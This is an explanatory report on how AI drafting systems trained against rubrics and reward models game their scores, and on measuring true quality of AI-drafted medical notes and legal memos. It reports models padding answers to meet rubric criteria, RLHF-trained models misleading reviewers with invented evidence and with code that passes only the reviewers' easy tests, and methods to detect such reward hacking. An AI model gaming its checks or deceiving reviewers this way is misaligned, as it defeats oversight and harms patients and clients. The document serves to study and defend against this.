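The mix of criteria in the rubrics is a likely explanation. An AI classifier sorted 12,956 criteria by what the verifier had to check. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that reward the absence of faults, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

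Mahmoud and colleagues point out that someone writing a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain but can hardly list every way it might mislead. The easiest way to raise the score is therefore to add material, and the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more inclusion criteria made more claims and also more false claims, although the proportion of false claims barely changed. At the same error rate, an answer with three times as many claims gives a patient three times as many errors.

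The comparison without the rubric wasn't wholly neutral, because its instructions required the judges to count false claims and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That rule is sensible for medicine, but it partly determined the result. The separate drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to these instructions.

On HealthBench's questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original test questions. HealthBench gives fault criteria more weight, 22.5%, but the researchers tested the same trained model on these new questions without training one on HealthBench's criteria, so the smaller drop does not show that balanced rubrics solve the problem. They name extra fault criteria and different weights as next steps but have not yet tested them.

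The experiment also has more basic limits. All the main judges were models and may share blind spots, though each agreed fairly well with medical and science experts in a separate check. The central comparison used one 7-billion-parameter model, which is very small by 2026 standards, and the researchers ran each training set-up only once. No doctor or patient used the answers. The experiment shows that a rubric score and a broader judgment of quality can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do so in commercial systems.

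### Earlier warnings

Researchers had seen scores diverge from quality before they trained models on rubrics. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used one large reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model to score well on the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

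Some of their experiments involved no training of the language model at all. In "best-of-*n*" selection, the model writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A law firm does the same if it generates 20 memos and files the one its checking software prefers. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that

true score = *d*(α − β*d*),

measured from a starting value of zero. The distance *d* describes how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual output, α how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly it starts to do harm. The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Since *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, choosing from 10 answers gives a distance of about 1.2 and choosing from 1,000 gives about 2.4. If 10 happened to be the best number for some reward model, picking from 1,000 would wipe out the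 whole gain.

For reinforcement learning, the formula is *d*(α − β log *d*), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more preference data improved the results. Penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point, a common safeguard, had much the same effect as stopping training early.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and correcting for answer length did not solve the problem. The exact relationship with the amount of preference data is still an open question. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount but did not find a law for it.

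These experiments left open whether such training would also fool people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human reviewers on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model using human ratings or predictions of those ratings. In one task, 35 reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage several pages long (roughly 5,000 tokens). In the other, ten engineering and computing students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run.

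After training, the share of output that reviewers approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but correctness barely improved. In one version of the reading task, the reviewers' catch rate, the share of wrong answers they rejected, fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. In the programming task, it fell by 18.3 points.

Nobody had asked the trained model to mislead anyone, but in the reading task it backed wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests because they had noticed that reviewers usually tried a couple of simple ones. The trained model then wrote programs that passed the reviewers' own tests but failed on harder inputs. These programs were also more difficult to read.

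The models were small, and reviewers had only three minutes to read several pages. With more time, they would presumably catch more. But a partner with seven minutes to review a memo is in much the same position, and a catch rate measured before the drafting model's latest round of training may be badly out of date.

### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish, and each has a counterpart in document review.

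*Regressional* failure comes from noise in the measure. Suppose a firm picks the highest-scoring of 20 memos. Some of that memo's lead is luck, so it will usually be worse than its score suggests. If quality and noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, a memo that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points better than the average memo. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to correct, because one can estimate the noise and discount the score. Picking the top memo is still the right choice. As Gao and colleagues point out, such noise can't make true quality fall as the score rises, so the fall in their experiment must have had another cause.

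*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation pushes a document outside the range in which the measure worked. Among discharge letters of half a page to two pages, the longer ones may well be more useful, but in a six-page letter the next doctor may miss the allergy on page four. Tests on letters of ordinary length would not reveal this problem.

*Causal* failure happens when the measure correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, adding footnotes to a finished memo adds no research.

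*Adversarial* failure requires someone with a different goal. For example, a supplier that earns a fee for every approved care note might discover that the verifier gives credit for the words "risks were discussed". It might then add them to every note, even when nobody discussed risks during the visit.

Real failures mix these mechanisms. The long discharge letter, which can arise without an adversary, involves a causal failure, because adding items doesn't make the dose right, and perhaps an extremal one, because of its length.

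*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing a measure too far is merely useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. If a rubric sometimes scores a terrible document very highly, selecting strongly for high scores will tend to find such documents, even if the rubric's average error on ordinary drafts looks acceptable.

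### Telling gaming from improvement

Training against a rubric can raise a model's score by improving its work, as when the model learns to include a follow-up date that patients need. Research on strategic classification, which studies how people respond when a formula decides whether they get a loan or a job, offers a formal way to distinguish real improvement from exploiting gaps in the scoring.

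*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes a true quantity from a formula's prediction of it. Someone who knows the formula may change their features in response. The change is an improvement if it causes the true quantity to rise, and gaming if it changes only the prediction. For a discharge letter, the true quantity is substantive quality and the prediction is the rubric score. Telling improvement from gaming requires asking what the letter's quality would have been without the change.

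A single revision can both improve the work and exploit the rubric. If a model adds the follow-up date, which helps, and a generic paragraph about healthy living, which doesn't, each may earn one point. This counts as gaming under the first section's definition, because the score rises by more than the quality does.

An auditor often can't tell which criteria are easy to game just by reading the rubric. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) gives a reason. People can change a visible feature through a step that nobody observes, and that step may or may not affect what the feature is meant to measure. For example, an author can add ten footnotes to a memo by reading ten more cases or by pasting in ten references, and the footnote criterion looks the same in both cases.

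Designing a gate that rewards only improvement is harder still. According to the review of earlier work in *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), doing so always involves working out what causes what, and so depends on assumptions about causes. An institution can at least run the comparison that Mahmoud and colleagues ran, giving the old and new versions of a drafting system the same tasks and asking judges who can't see the rubric which documents are better. If the new version scores higher on the rubric but the judges prefer the old version's documents, the extra points probably came from gaming.

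### Three remedies tried in training

One way to make a rubric harder to exploit is to change it during training. Under a fixed rubric, a model that learns to open every answer with a neat summary can earn the "well organised" point on thousands of prompts. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single trick earns points every time. The method scores all answers to the same prompt with the same shortened rubric, which keeps their scores comparable, and uses the full rubric for evaluation.

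They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, then tested them on separate benchmarks with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much to run. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for their largest model (8 billion parameters).

| | No dropout | About half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best score | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Medicine, average late in training | 28.2% | 30.1% |
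| Science, best score | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Science, average late in training | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without. The best score without dropout was about 10 points above the late average with it, so a developer who checked progress with the stronger judge would do better to stop near the peak, and dropout is most useful to someone who can't tell when to stop.

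Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered the task. Shifting weight towards the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones did even worse. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together raised scores late in training by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. If three criteria repeat the same demand and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time, and any that remain keep rewarding answers that exploit them. Nearly all these results come from single training runs.

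Dropout can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks, or strengthen a weak one. If five of the ten criteria for the discharge letters are dropped at random, the long letter with the wrong dose scores higher in 171 of the 252 possible combinations, the letters tie in 66, and the short, correct letter scores higher in only 15. The stronger judge in these experiments also used a rubric, so it could miss the kind of harm that appeared only when Mahmoud and colleagues removed the rubric.

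A different group tries to close the gaps before training starts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have one model attack a draft rubric by writing a bad answer that earns full marks. In their example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the rubric checks only the capital. A separate judge confirms that the fault is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. (Revision can also make a rubric worse, as a later section explains.)

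The researchers tested the finished rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. These rubrics ranked 77.09% of pairs correctly, compared with 73.97% for the best rival method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The number of criteria hardly grew. Writing out the bad answers seems to matter, because accuracy was 71.69% when the attacking model only described possible faults. Models trained on the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons.

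The models did well on tests that adjust for length and formatting, which suggests that they weren't simply padding their answers. But this is only indirect evidence about gaming, because the researchers did not track true quality through training to see whether it fell. The method also counts an attack only if the bad answer earns full marks, and it weights all criteria equally. Given a discharge-letter rubric without a dose criterion, the cycle could find the gap and add the criterion. That would produce the rubric from the start of this section, which ranks the dangerous letter first. The cycle would then miss that letter, because it no longer earns full marks.

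If neither method can guarantee a sound rubric, developers need to notice when training goes wrong. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test for methods of detecting this by planting a known weakness in the verifier. The verifier gave a bonus to answers with an irrelevant trait, such as particular words, a set format, a blessing or praise for the answer itself. The researchers also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could tell roughly when the model began to exploit it.

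Exploitation appeared in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the trait was already correlated with good answers. This is a problem for reviewers, who are least likely to object to a feature they associate with good work.

Wang and colleagues then gave an AI agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and scores from each run, but no hint of the planted weakness. The agent compared early answers with late ones to find patterns that had become more common. Its best version found the problem in all six runs and dated the start to within 20 steps on average, although it was 82 steps late in one run. Simpler monitors that examined the model's written reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six. The comparison included only runs in which exploitation had occurred, so it could test timing but not false alarms. The agent detects exploitation but doesn't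 correct it, and the researchers tested it on a single 4-billion-parameter model with one planted weakness at a time, whereas real verifiers have many.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write ten answers to each prompt, and compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two likelihoods narrows while the model is learning to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the panel's peak score, so a developer tracking it would have stopped training at about the right time. The verifier's own score kept climbing almost to the end.

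With the strong verifier, the gap kept narrowing until training ended, so it gave no reason to stop. But in medicine, the model from that run lost to the original model on 78.4% of prompts when judges compared them without the rubric. The warning signal tracks how well the model meets the rubric, so it can't detect faults the rubric leaves out.

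## Choosing the outcome and measuring real quality

To find faults that a rubric leaves out, an institution needs a standard from outside the review process. The best starting point is what happens after approval to the people the work is meant to serve.

### Four decisions in order

1. Name the person served. For a lease memo this is the tenant, rather than the partner who signs it.
2. State what the work must let that person do or avoid. The tenant has to leave on the right date without an unexpected bill.
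3. Choose an outcome that shows whether this happened, and a date for measuring it. Six months after she gives notice, the firm could ask how much she has had to pay beyond what the memo predicted.
4. Choose the closest measure of quality that is available sooner, such as the number and gravity of the memo's legal errors.

An institution that starts with the fourth decision will usually pick whatever its software already counts. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe a health care algorithm whose designers chose a measurable target, the insurer's costs, instead of patients' needs, and it enrolled too few Black patients.

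The date in the third decision is a compromise, because after two weeks the landlord may not have replied, and after three years the tenant's finances will depend on much besides the memo. Very rare outcomes are also hard to use. Few patients are injured because of a bad note, so a clinic might instead count prescriptions that conflict with a known allergy or a current medicine within 90 days. The pupil could write the next unaided essay three weeks after the feedback, and a teacher who hasn't seen the feedback should mark it. Someone other than the drafter or reviewer should record the outcome, since the partner who signed the memo may sincerely believe the dispute was the landlord's fault.

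The third decision is close to measuring utility in the sense that the first section took from Mondal and Bhardwaj. They write it as

*U* = *C*(after) − *C*(before).

where *C* is a list of abilities, each measured separately. The "before" term can have two meanings. An evaluator who wants to know whether the tool helps at the moment of use compares the pupil's essay written with the tool to one she writes without it in the same week. An evaluator who wants to know whether she has learned anything compares her unaided writing after a term with her unaided writing at the start. A pupil could gain a lot on the first comparison and nothing on the second. Mondal and Bhardwaj allow a weighted total for reporting but keep the separate measures, because a total can hide a loss.

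Their framework is a proposal, illustrated with an invented company deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant. They don't show that an institution using the method would choose better systems. Pupils tend to improve over a term anyway, so a before-and-after difference needs a comparison group. The definition also suits the pupil better than the patient, because the patient's own abilities needn't change when another doctor reads an accurate note about her.

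### When a proxy can stand in for the outcome

The law firm won't want to wait six months to decide whether to keep a drafting tool, so it will be tempted to decide on the quality score alone. Medical researchers face the same temptation, because heart attacks may take years to appear in a drug trial, while cholesterol changes in weeks. An early measure used in place of the outcome is called a surrogate endpoint.

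*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) describes how this went wrong with hormone replacement therapy. People with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, and the therapy lowers cholesterol, so researchers had long assumed it would protect women's hearts. A randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events. Statins also lower cholesterol but do reduce such events, so the same fall in cholesterol went with opposite results depending on the drug.

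The paper also shows that even a perfect correlation is not enough. It argues this graphically, but an example with invented numbers makes the same point. Suppose each point on a quality score goes with exactly $10 in client savings for memos written by associates, and $6 for AI drafts. Within each group, the score predicts savings perfectly. If associates' memos average 60 points and AI drafts average 80, clients save an average of $600 per associate memo and $480 per AI draft. A firm that switched to AI drafting would raise its average score by a third, but its clients would save $120 less per memo.

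In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for a surrogate, which Espeland, O'Leary and colleagues (2005), in *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events*, set out as four conditions. If the "treatment" is a switch from human to AI drafting, they become:

1. The switch changes what happens to clients.
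2. The switch changes the quality score.
3. Clients with higher-scoring memos tend to do better.
4. Among memos with the same score, clients do equally well whether a person or an AI system wrote the draft.

A correlation shows only that a proxy meets the third condition. In the invented memo example, the score meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth, because a memo that scores 80 points saves $800 if an associate wrote it and $480 if the AI system did. Any score that rewards polish is likely to fail in the same way, because a weak memo can now look like several days of careful work.

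An institution can test the fourth condition on old documents whose outcomes it knows. Espeland and colleagues did the equivalent for statins, using the thickness of an artery wall in the neck as the surrogate. Across several trials, statins cut the odds of a cardiovascular event to 0.48 times the odds without them. If wall thickness accounted for the whole benefit, that ratio should have moved to 1 once the analysis adjusted for thickness. It moved to 0.64, from which they estimated that thickness accounted for about 30% of the effect. In a trial of a different treatment, the ratio of risks moved from 0.41 to 1.1, so the surrogate seemed to account for the whole effect. They warn that measurement error can make a surrogate look weaker than it is, and that a surrogate that works for statins may fail for other drugs. By the same reasoning, a score that the firm validated on last year's drafting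 tool needs another check when the supplier retrains the tool.

Hardly any institution will meet this standard in full. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement very high and probably unrealistic. Meeting it isn't enough either. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the criteria ignore causes that the surrogate and the outcome share. For example, simple lease disputes produce both high-scoring memos and happy tenants, so the score may get credit for a good outcome that came from the case being easy. A memo can also cause harm that the score doesn't measure, such as by disclosing a confidential detail.

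Quality scores are still useful, because a sudden fall gives the firm good reason to investigate months before it sees any outcomes. But a rise after a change of tool is weak evidence that clients are better off until the firm has checked how some of them fared.

### Scoring claims and omissions

A quality score has a better chance of passing Prentice's test if it measures the things that hurt people. One way to build such a score is to split the document into claims and check each against its source. "Takes 5 mg of warfarin daily and has no allergies" contains two claims, and the checker looks for each one in the recording and the prescription record. A claim with no support counts as an error even if it sounds plausible.

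Omissions should be counted separately. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note. Medical residents and researchers read out scripts based on 11 real consultations. The 44 draft notes contained 127 errors, 88 of them omissions, and only 13 drafts had no errors. Biro and colleagues think omissions may also be the hardest errors for a clinician to spot, so before opening the draft, the checker should list what the note must contain.

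Comparing the draft with the recording won't reveal every omission. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in nursing at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that a scribe can document only what somebody says aloud. If the doctor feels a lump and doesn't mention it, neither the draft nor the recording will contain it. The checker has to ask the doctor about physical findings soon after the visit.

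Each error then needs a weight for the harm it could do. The scale might give 1 to an error that affects nobody's care, 3 to one that could cause a delay or a wasted appointment, and 10 to one that could cause serious injury. The score for a document is

harm score = Σ *w* × *e* over its claims + Σ *w* × *m* over the required items,

where *w* is the weight, *e* is 1 if a claim is false or unsupported, and *m* is 1 if a required item is missing. Lower is better.

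Suppose there are two drafts of a note about a patient with back pain who mentions her penicillin allergy. The short draft makes 12 claims, all true, but leaves out the allergy. The long draft makes 40 claims and includes the allergy, but gets three trivial details about her job and family wrong.

| | Short draft | Long draft |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 12 of 12 (100%) | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Missing items | Penicillin allergy (weight 10) | None |
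| Harm score | 10 | 3 |

The short draft has a higher percentage of true claims, but the harm score reverses the order, as the patient would surely want. The harm score is also a total rather than a rate, because a drafting tool could halve its error rate by adding 40 true but pointless claims, which would not improve its total.

The clinic must also decide what counts as a seriously flawed note, since the catch rate depends on it. A single error of weight 10 is a better cut-off than a total of 10, because minor errors such as misspelt street names can add up to 10 without endangering anybody. Two people should assign the weights separately and compare them. They may agree less than they expect. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) found only moderate agreement among eight trained coders who sorted doctors' changes to AI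 drafts by type (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The last part of the measure is whether the reader can use the document. The long draft has a low harm score, but the allergy may be hard to find among 40 claims. The clinic could give the note to a doctor who has never met the patient, allow two minutes, and ask for the patient's allergies, current doses and next appointment. Asking whether the note was clear would be easier but less reliable, because people can be confident about something they have misunderstood.

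### Scoring a legal memo

Suppose the tenant wants to leave because her heating failed, and the memo tells her that she may. Four questions cover most of what could go wrong.

| Question | What the checker compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the authority exist? | The citation with a legal database | There is no such case |
| Does it support the point? | The memo's sentence with the judgment | The court required a month without heating, but the memo says any loss of heating is enough |
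| Is contrary authority included? | The memo with a fresh search | A later appeal decision narrowed the rule |
| Does the advice fit the facts? | The advice with the lease and the client's emails | The lease requires written notice of faults, and she telephoned |

A lawyer should search for contrary authority before reading the memo, because a confident memo influences where they look and when they stop. The lawyer also needs the client's file to compare the advice with the facts.

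A firm that worries mainly about invented cases may be surprised that missing the notice clause has a higher harm weight than a false citation. If the memo states the law correctly and never goes to court, a false citation might do the tenant no harm, while missing the notice clause could leave her owing rent on a flat she has already left. A false citation should still make the checker read the rest of the memo more closely, and it would deserve a much higher weight in a court filing.

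To test understanding, the firm can ask the tenant, after she reads the memo, when she can leave, what she must do first, and what leaving may cost if the landlord objects. It compares her answers with those of a lawyer who has read the lease. If she gets the date wrong, the memo has failed her even if every sentence in it is true. The firm would still have to check whether tenants with low-harm memos end up with fewer unexpected bills.

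### What existing measures miss

Checking claims one by one is slow, and institutions mostly rely on cheaper measures.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Note-quality scale | Raters' opinion of accuracy, organisation and so on | One dangerous error in a good note |
| Edit distance | How much the reviewer changed | Errors the reviewer didn't notice |
| Satisfaction | How the exchange felt | Whether the task succeeded |
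| Rubric total | Listed criteria that the verifier credits | Faults that nobody listed |

The last section covered rubric totals, including the tendency to reward adding material. The other three have their own problems.

The largest comparison of AI scribes with clinicians described here used a note-quality scale. Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration recorded five simulated primary care visits and gave the audio to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes on ten qualities without knowing whether a clinician or an AI had written them, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five visits. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) gives the average scores out of 50 for three of the visits.

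| Visit | Clinicians | AI scribes |
|---|---|---|
| Back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| Chest pain | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Heart failure | 38.4 | 32.8 |

The gap was three to four times as wide in the noisy visit as in the other two, so a clinic with quiet rooms might see a much smaller difference. The averages may also hide a good product, because the researchers' contracts barred them from interpreting results for specific vendors. The raters scored drafts that no doctor had edited, so the study can't show how good the notes are after review. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow in Oregon, told Federal Practitioner that research hasn't examined the edited note that goes into the patient's chart.

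The scale also gives grave errors too little weight. If its ten qualities carry five points each, a note that scored zero for accuracy and full marks for everything else would total 45, more than the clinicians averaged in any of these visits. A hospital using such a scale should look at the accuracy and thoroughness scores separately.

Edit distance, which measures how much a reviewer changes a draft, is attractive because software can calculate it for every document. Harvey et al. (2026) report that, by providers' own estimates, 84% of an AI scribe's notes needed changes to less than a quarter of their content. But a doctor who signs a bad draft without reading it changes nothing. Edit distance therefore falls as reviewers become less careful, which makes it unsuitable for judging them.

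It also treats all changes alike. Guo and colleagues examined 713 edits in 200 notes that doctors had changed. Of these edits, 40% involved tests and other orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medicines, while about 7% concerned tone and certainty. In one example, a doctor changes "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to "500 mg". Adding a sentence to say that it was a pleasure to see the patient would be a longer edit, but a less important one.

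*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) develops a more careful version for doctors' replies to patients' online messages. It uses about 144,000 of 146,000 conversations from a rural US health system to train models, and tests drafts on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. A model trained for the purpose compares each draft with a clinician's reply and calculates the share of the draft that the clinician would keep (precision, *P*) and the share of the clinician's reply already in the draft (recall, *R*). The score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

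The best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra guidance on what clinicians' replies contain, scored 0.26 on the set of 100, which used partly synthetic messages. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 26% reduction in editing, assuming that adding and deleting text take equal effort. But when they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24, so a good colleague's reply would apparently need about as much rewriting as the AI system's. A low score may therefore mean that the draft is bad, or only that clinicians write differently from one another.

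A separate count of the topics in each reply is more informative than edit distance. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special guidance or training did so in 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of their replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and wrote that she felt constantly sick. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require some changes to her diet. The doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant, which edit distance would record as one changed sentence.

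The same press release says that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing their own replies. That could be true, but the study didn't time anyone, and Dartmouth lists editing time as a subject for future work.

### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Satisfaction scores seem closer to the person served because that person often gives them. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), who work at Amazon, tested how well these scores track success in customer service. Companies often choose between AI agents by having each one talk to simulated customers and having a second model score the conversations. The researchers ran 25 agent configurations on retail and airline tasks where software could check, mainly from the company's database, whether the agent had done what the customer needed.

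Three people then rated 150 of the conversations without knowing the results. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed the customer's task, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample, so a high rating was no evidence of success. One conversation that stopped halfway through the task still received an average rating of 4.6 out of 7. The raters were reading transcripts of simulated customers, and a real traveller whose flight was still wrong would presumably become less satisfied later. But in a separate set of maths tutoring conversations, 38.7% of those that people rated at least 8 out of 10 had ended in a wrong answer.

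A model judge did better when it was given the customer's goal and the agent's actions. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations in that larger set. Its ranking of the 25 configurations closely matched their true success rates (a correlation of 0.94). But when two configurations had success rates within ten percentage points, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time (plausible range 12% to 50%), about as often as a judge that rated only satisfaction (30%). Such close pairs are common when a company compares this month's version with last month's, so even a judge that ranks well overall can favor the worse version.

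### Why studies of AI writing disagree

The scribes' poor scores are hard to reconcile with a large body of research in which AI replies to patients look as good as doctors'. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies and concluded that the AI replies were empathetic and comparable in quality to those of human experts. In one of these studies, by Small and colleagues, 16 primary care doctors rated AI drafts as equal to real replies in information and better in communication style. In another, by Liu and colleagues, four doctors preferred GPT-4's answers to the real ones, though on only ten messages. But in dermatology, Reynolds and colleagues found that doctors and lay readers mostly preferred the doctors' replies to those of an older model.

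The tasks differ. A scribe has to pick out the important facts from a noisy conversation, while a model answering a message starts from a typed question. The human writing used for comparison also differs. The clinicians in the Veterans study wrote their notes outside a working clinic, perhaps with more care than usual, but many message studies used replies that doctors had sent during a working day. In one study that Hu and colleagues describe, AI replies were about three times as long as clinicians', which leaves more room for sympathy and explanation.

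The results also depend on who does the judging. Kim and colleagues, whose study is also in the review, found that lay readers were more satisfied with AI replies than with clinicians', but that their satisfaction didn't always match clinicians' ratings of the information. Labels also affected ratings in a urology study by Robinson and colleagues, where replies labelled as human scored higher for empathy than those labelled as a chatbot's.

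An average helpfulness rating can also hide a few dangerous replies. Chen and colleagues asked cancer doctors to assess GPT-4's draft replies to 100 invented patients. The drafts gave more extensive education than the doctors' own replies, but about 7% carried a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited. A score that weights replies by their potential harm would show this risk.

So to find out whether AI writes better than its doctors, a hospital needs to compare AI drafts with those doctors' work, on the kind of document it produces and after its own review. Counting favourable studies can't settle the question. Most of these studies measured opinions of the text, and a later section covers those that tracked what happened afterwards.

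### What patients find in their own notes

Patients can check some claims that nobody else can. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed patients at three US health systems that let patients read their doctors' notes. Of 22,889 people who had read at least one note in the past year, 21% said they had at some time found a mistake, and 42% of those called it serious, which is about 9% of all the readers.

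Bell and colleagues sorted 356 reports of very serious mistakes. The largest groups concerned diagnoses (27.5%), medical history (23.9%), and medicines or allergies (14.0%). One patient found a dose that was wrong by a factor of ten. Others said their notes described examinations that never took place, or found that the notes listed the wrong eye before surgery. In 23 cases the note described a different patient.

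The survey took place in 2017, before AI scribes were in general use, so these are mistakes in notes that people wrote and signed. The errors a clinic finds after adopting a scribe may not all come from the scribe. The researchers didn't check the patients' reports against the records, and some patients may have been wrong. Only 22% of those invited replied, and people who had found a mistake may have been more likely to reply.

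Counting complaints would also be misleading. Among patients with a master's degree or doctorate, 25.6% reported a mistake, compared with 12.0% of those with no education beyond high school. Bell and colleagues also found that 27% of people who had read four or more notes reported mistakes, compared with 10% of those who had read one. A clinic whose patients seldom read their notes could therefore have the fewest complaints even if its notes were the worst. It would learn more by choosing notes at random, phoning those patients within a few days, and asking about specific claims in the notes, such as whether the doctor examined their knee or which tablets they take each morning.

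## Planting known errors to test reviewers

Phone calls to patients can reveal errors in notes that doctors have already signed, but not how many errors the doctors removed before signing, so they can't be used to calculate the share of errors that review catches. To measure that share, someone has to know what is wrong with a draft before the reviewer opens it, and the simplest way is to plant the errors.

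### Setting up the test

A clinic that wants to test how its doctors review AI-drafted notes could take six steps.

1. Collect errors that its AI system has really made, using doctors' corrections, patients' complaints and checks against recordings.
2. Sort them by severity, with the harm weights from the last section, and by type, such as invented examinations, wrong doses and missing allergies.
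3. Put one error into each of a set of otherwise sound drafts, and prepare some drafts with no errors so that the test can count false rejections too.
4. Mix these drafts with ordinary work without telling reviewers which ones they are.
5. Take back every seeded draft once the reviewer has finished with it, whatever the verdict.
6. Count the catches separately for each type of error.

An edit or a rejection counts as a catch only if it deals with the planted error. For example, a doctor who corrects the grammar of a sentence but leaves the wrong dose in it has missed the error.

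Omissions take more care to plant than false statements. For example, the tester can delete a penicillin allergy from the draft but must leave it in the recording or the patient's record, or reviewers can't discover that it is missing. The tester also has to edit the surrounding text so that the deletion doesn't leave an obvious gap.

The drafts used in the test should resemble the ones that go wrong in practice. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British family doctors who used AI scribes. Of these, 38% reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% when the patient had a complex medical history. A test with errors planted only in short notes about sore throats would probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors in practice.

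### Twenty doctors and four flawed replies

Biro and colleagues, who ran the scribe test described in the last section, also tested reviewers in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in a hospital system around Baltimore and Washington, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each doctor received 18 messages from fictitious patients, edited the AI-drafted replies and "sent" them.

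Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes serious errors in four of the drafts. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about Covid vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

On average, the doctors missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts, so they caught about 33%, the same share as the hypothetical gate in the first section. Each error got past 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors, according to epocrates, and only five dealt with the child's ketoacidosis. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the flawed drafts unedited. One doctor corrected all four. That doctor may be unusually careful, but if every doctor had an independent one-in-three chance of catching each error, there would be a 22%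 chance that at least one of the 20 caught them all.

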